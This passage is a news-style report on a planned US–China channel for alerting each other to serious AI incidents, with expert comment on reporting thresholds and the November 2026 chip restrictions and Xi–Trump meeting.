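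Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and probably to assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

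A state planning a breakout would have no reason to announce it over such a channel. The other side could still use the channel to ask about an intrusion before responding, though the answer might be a lie. An early, detailed report of an accident would be more believable than a denial made after the victim had found the intruder.

The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were establishing it and expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development on 12 November. It is unclear whether the talks planned for that month took place.

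On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Three days later Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer communication on AI safety, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
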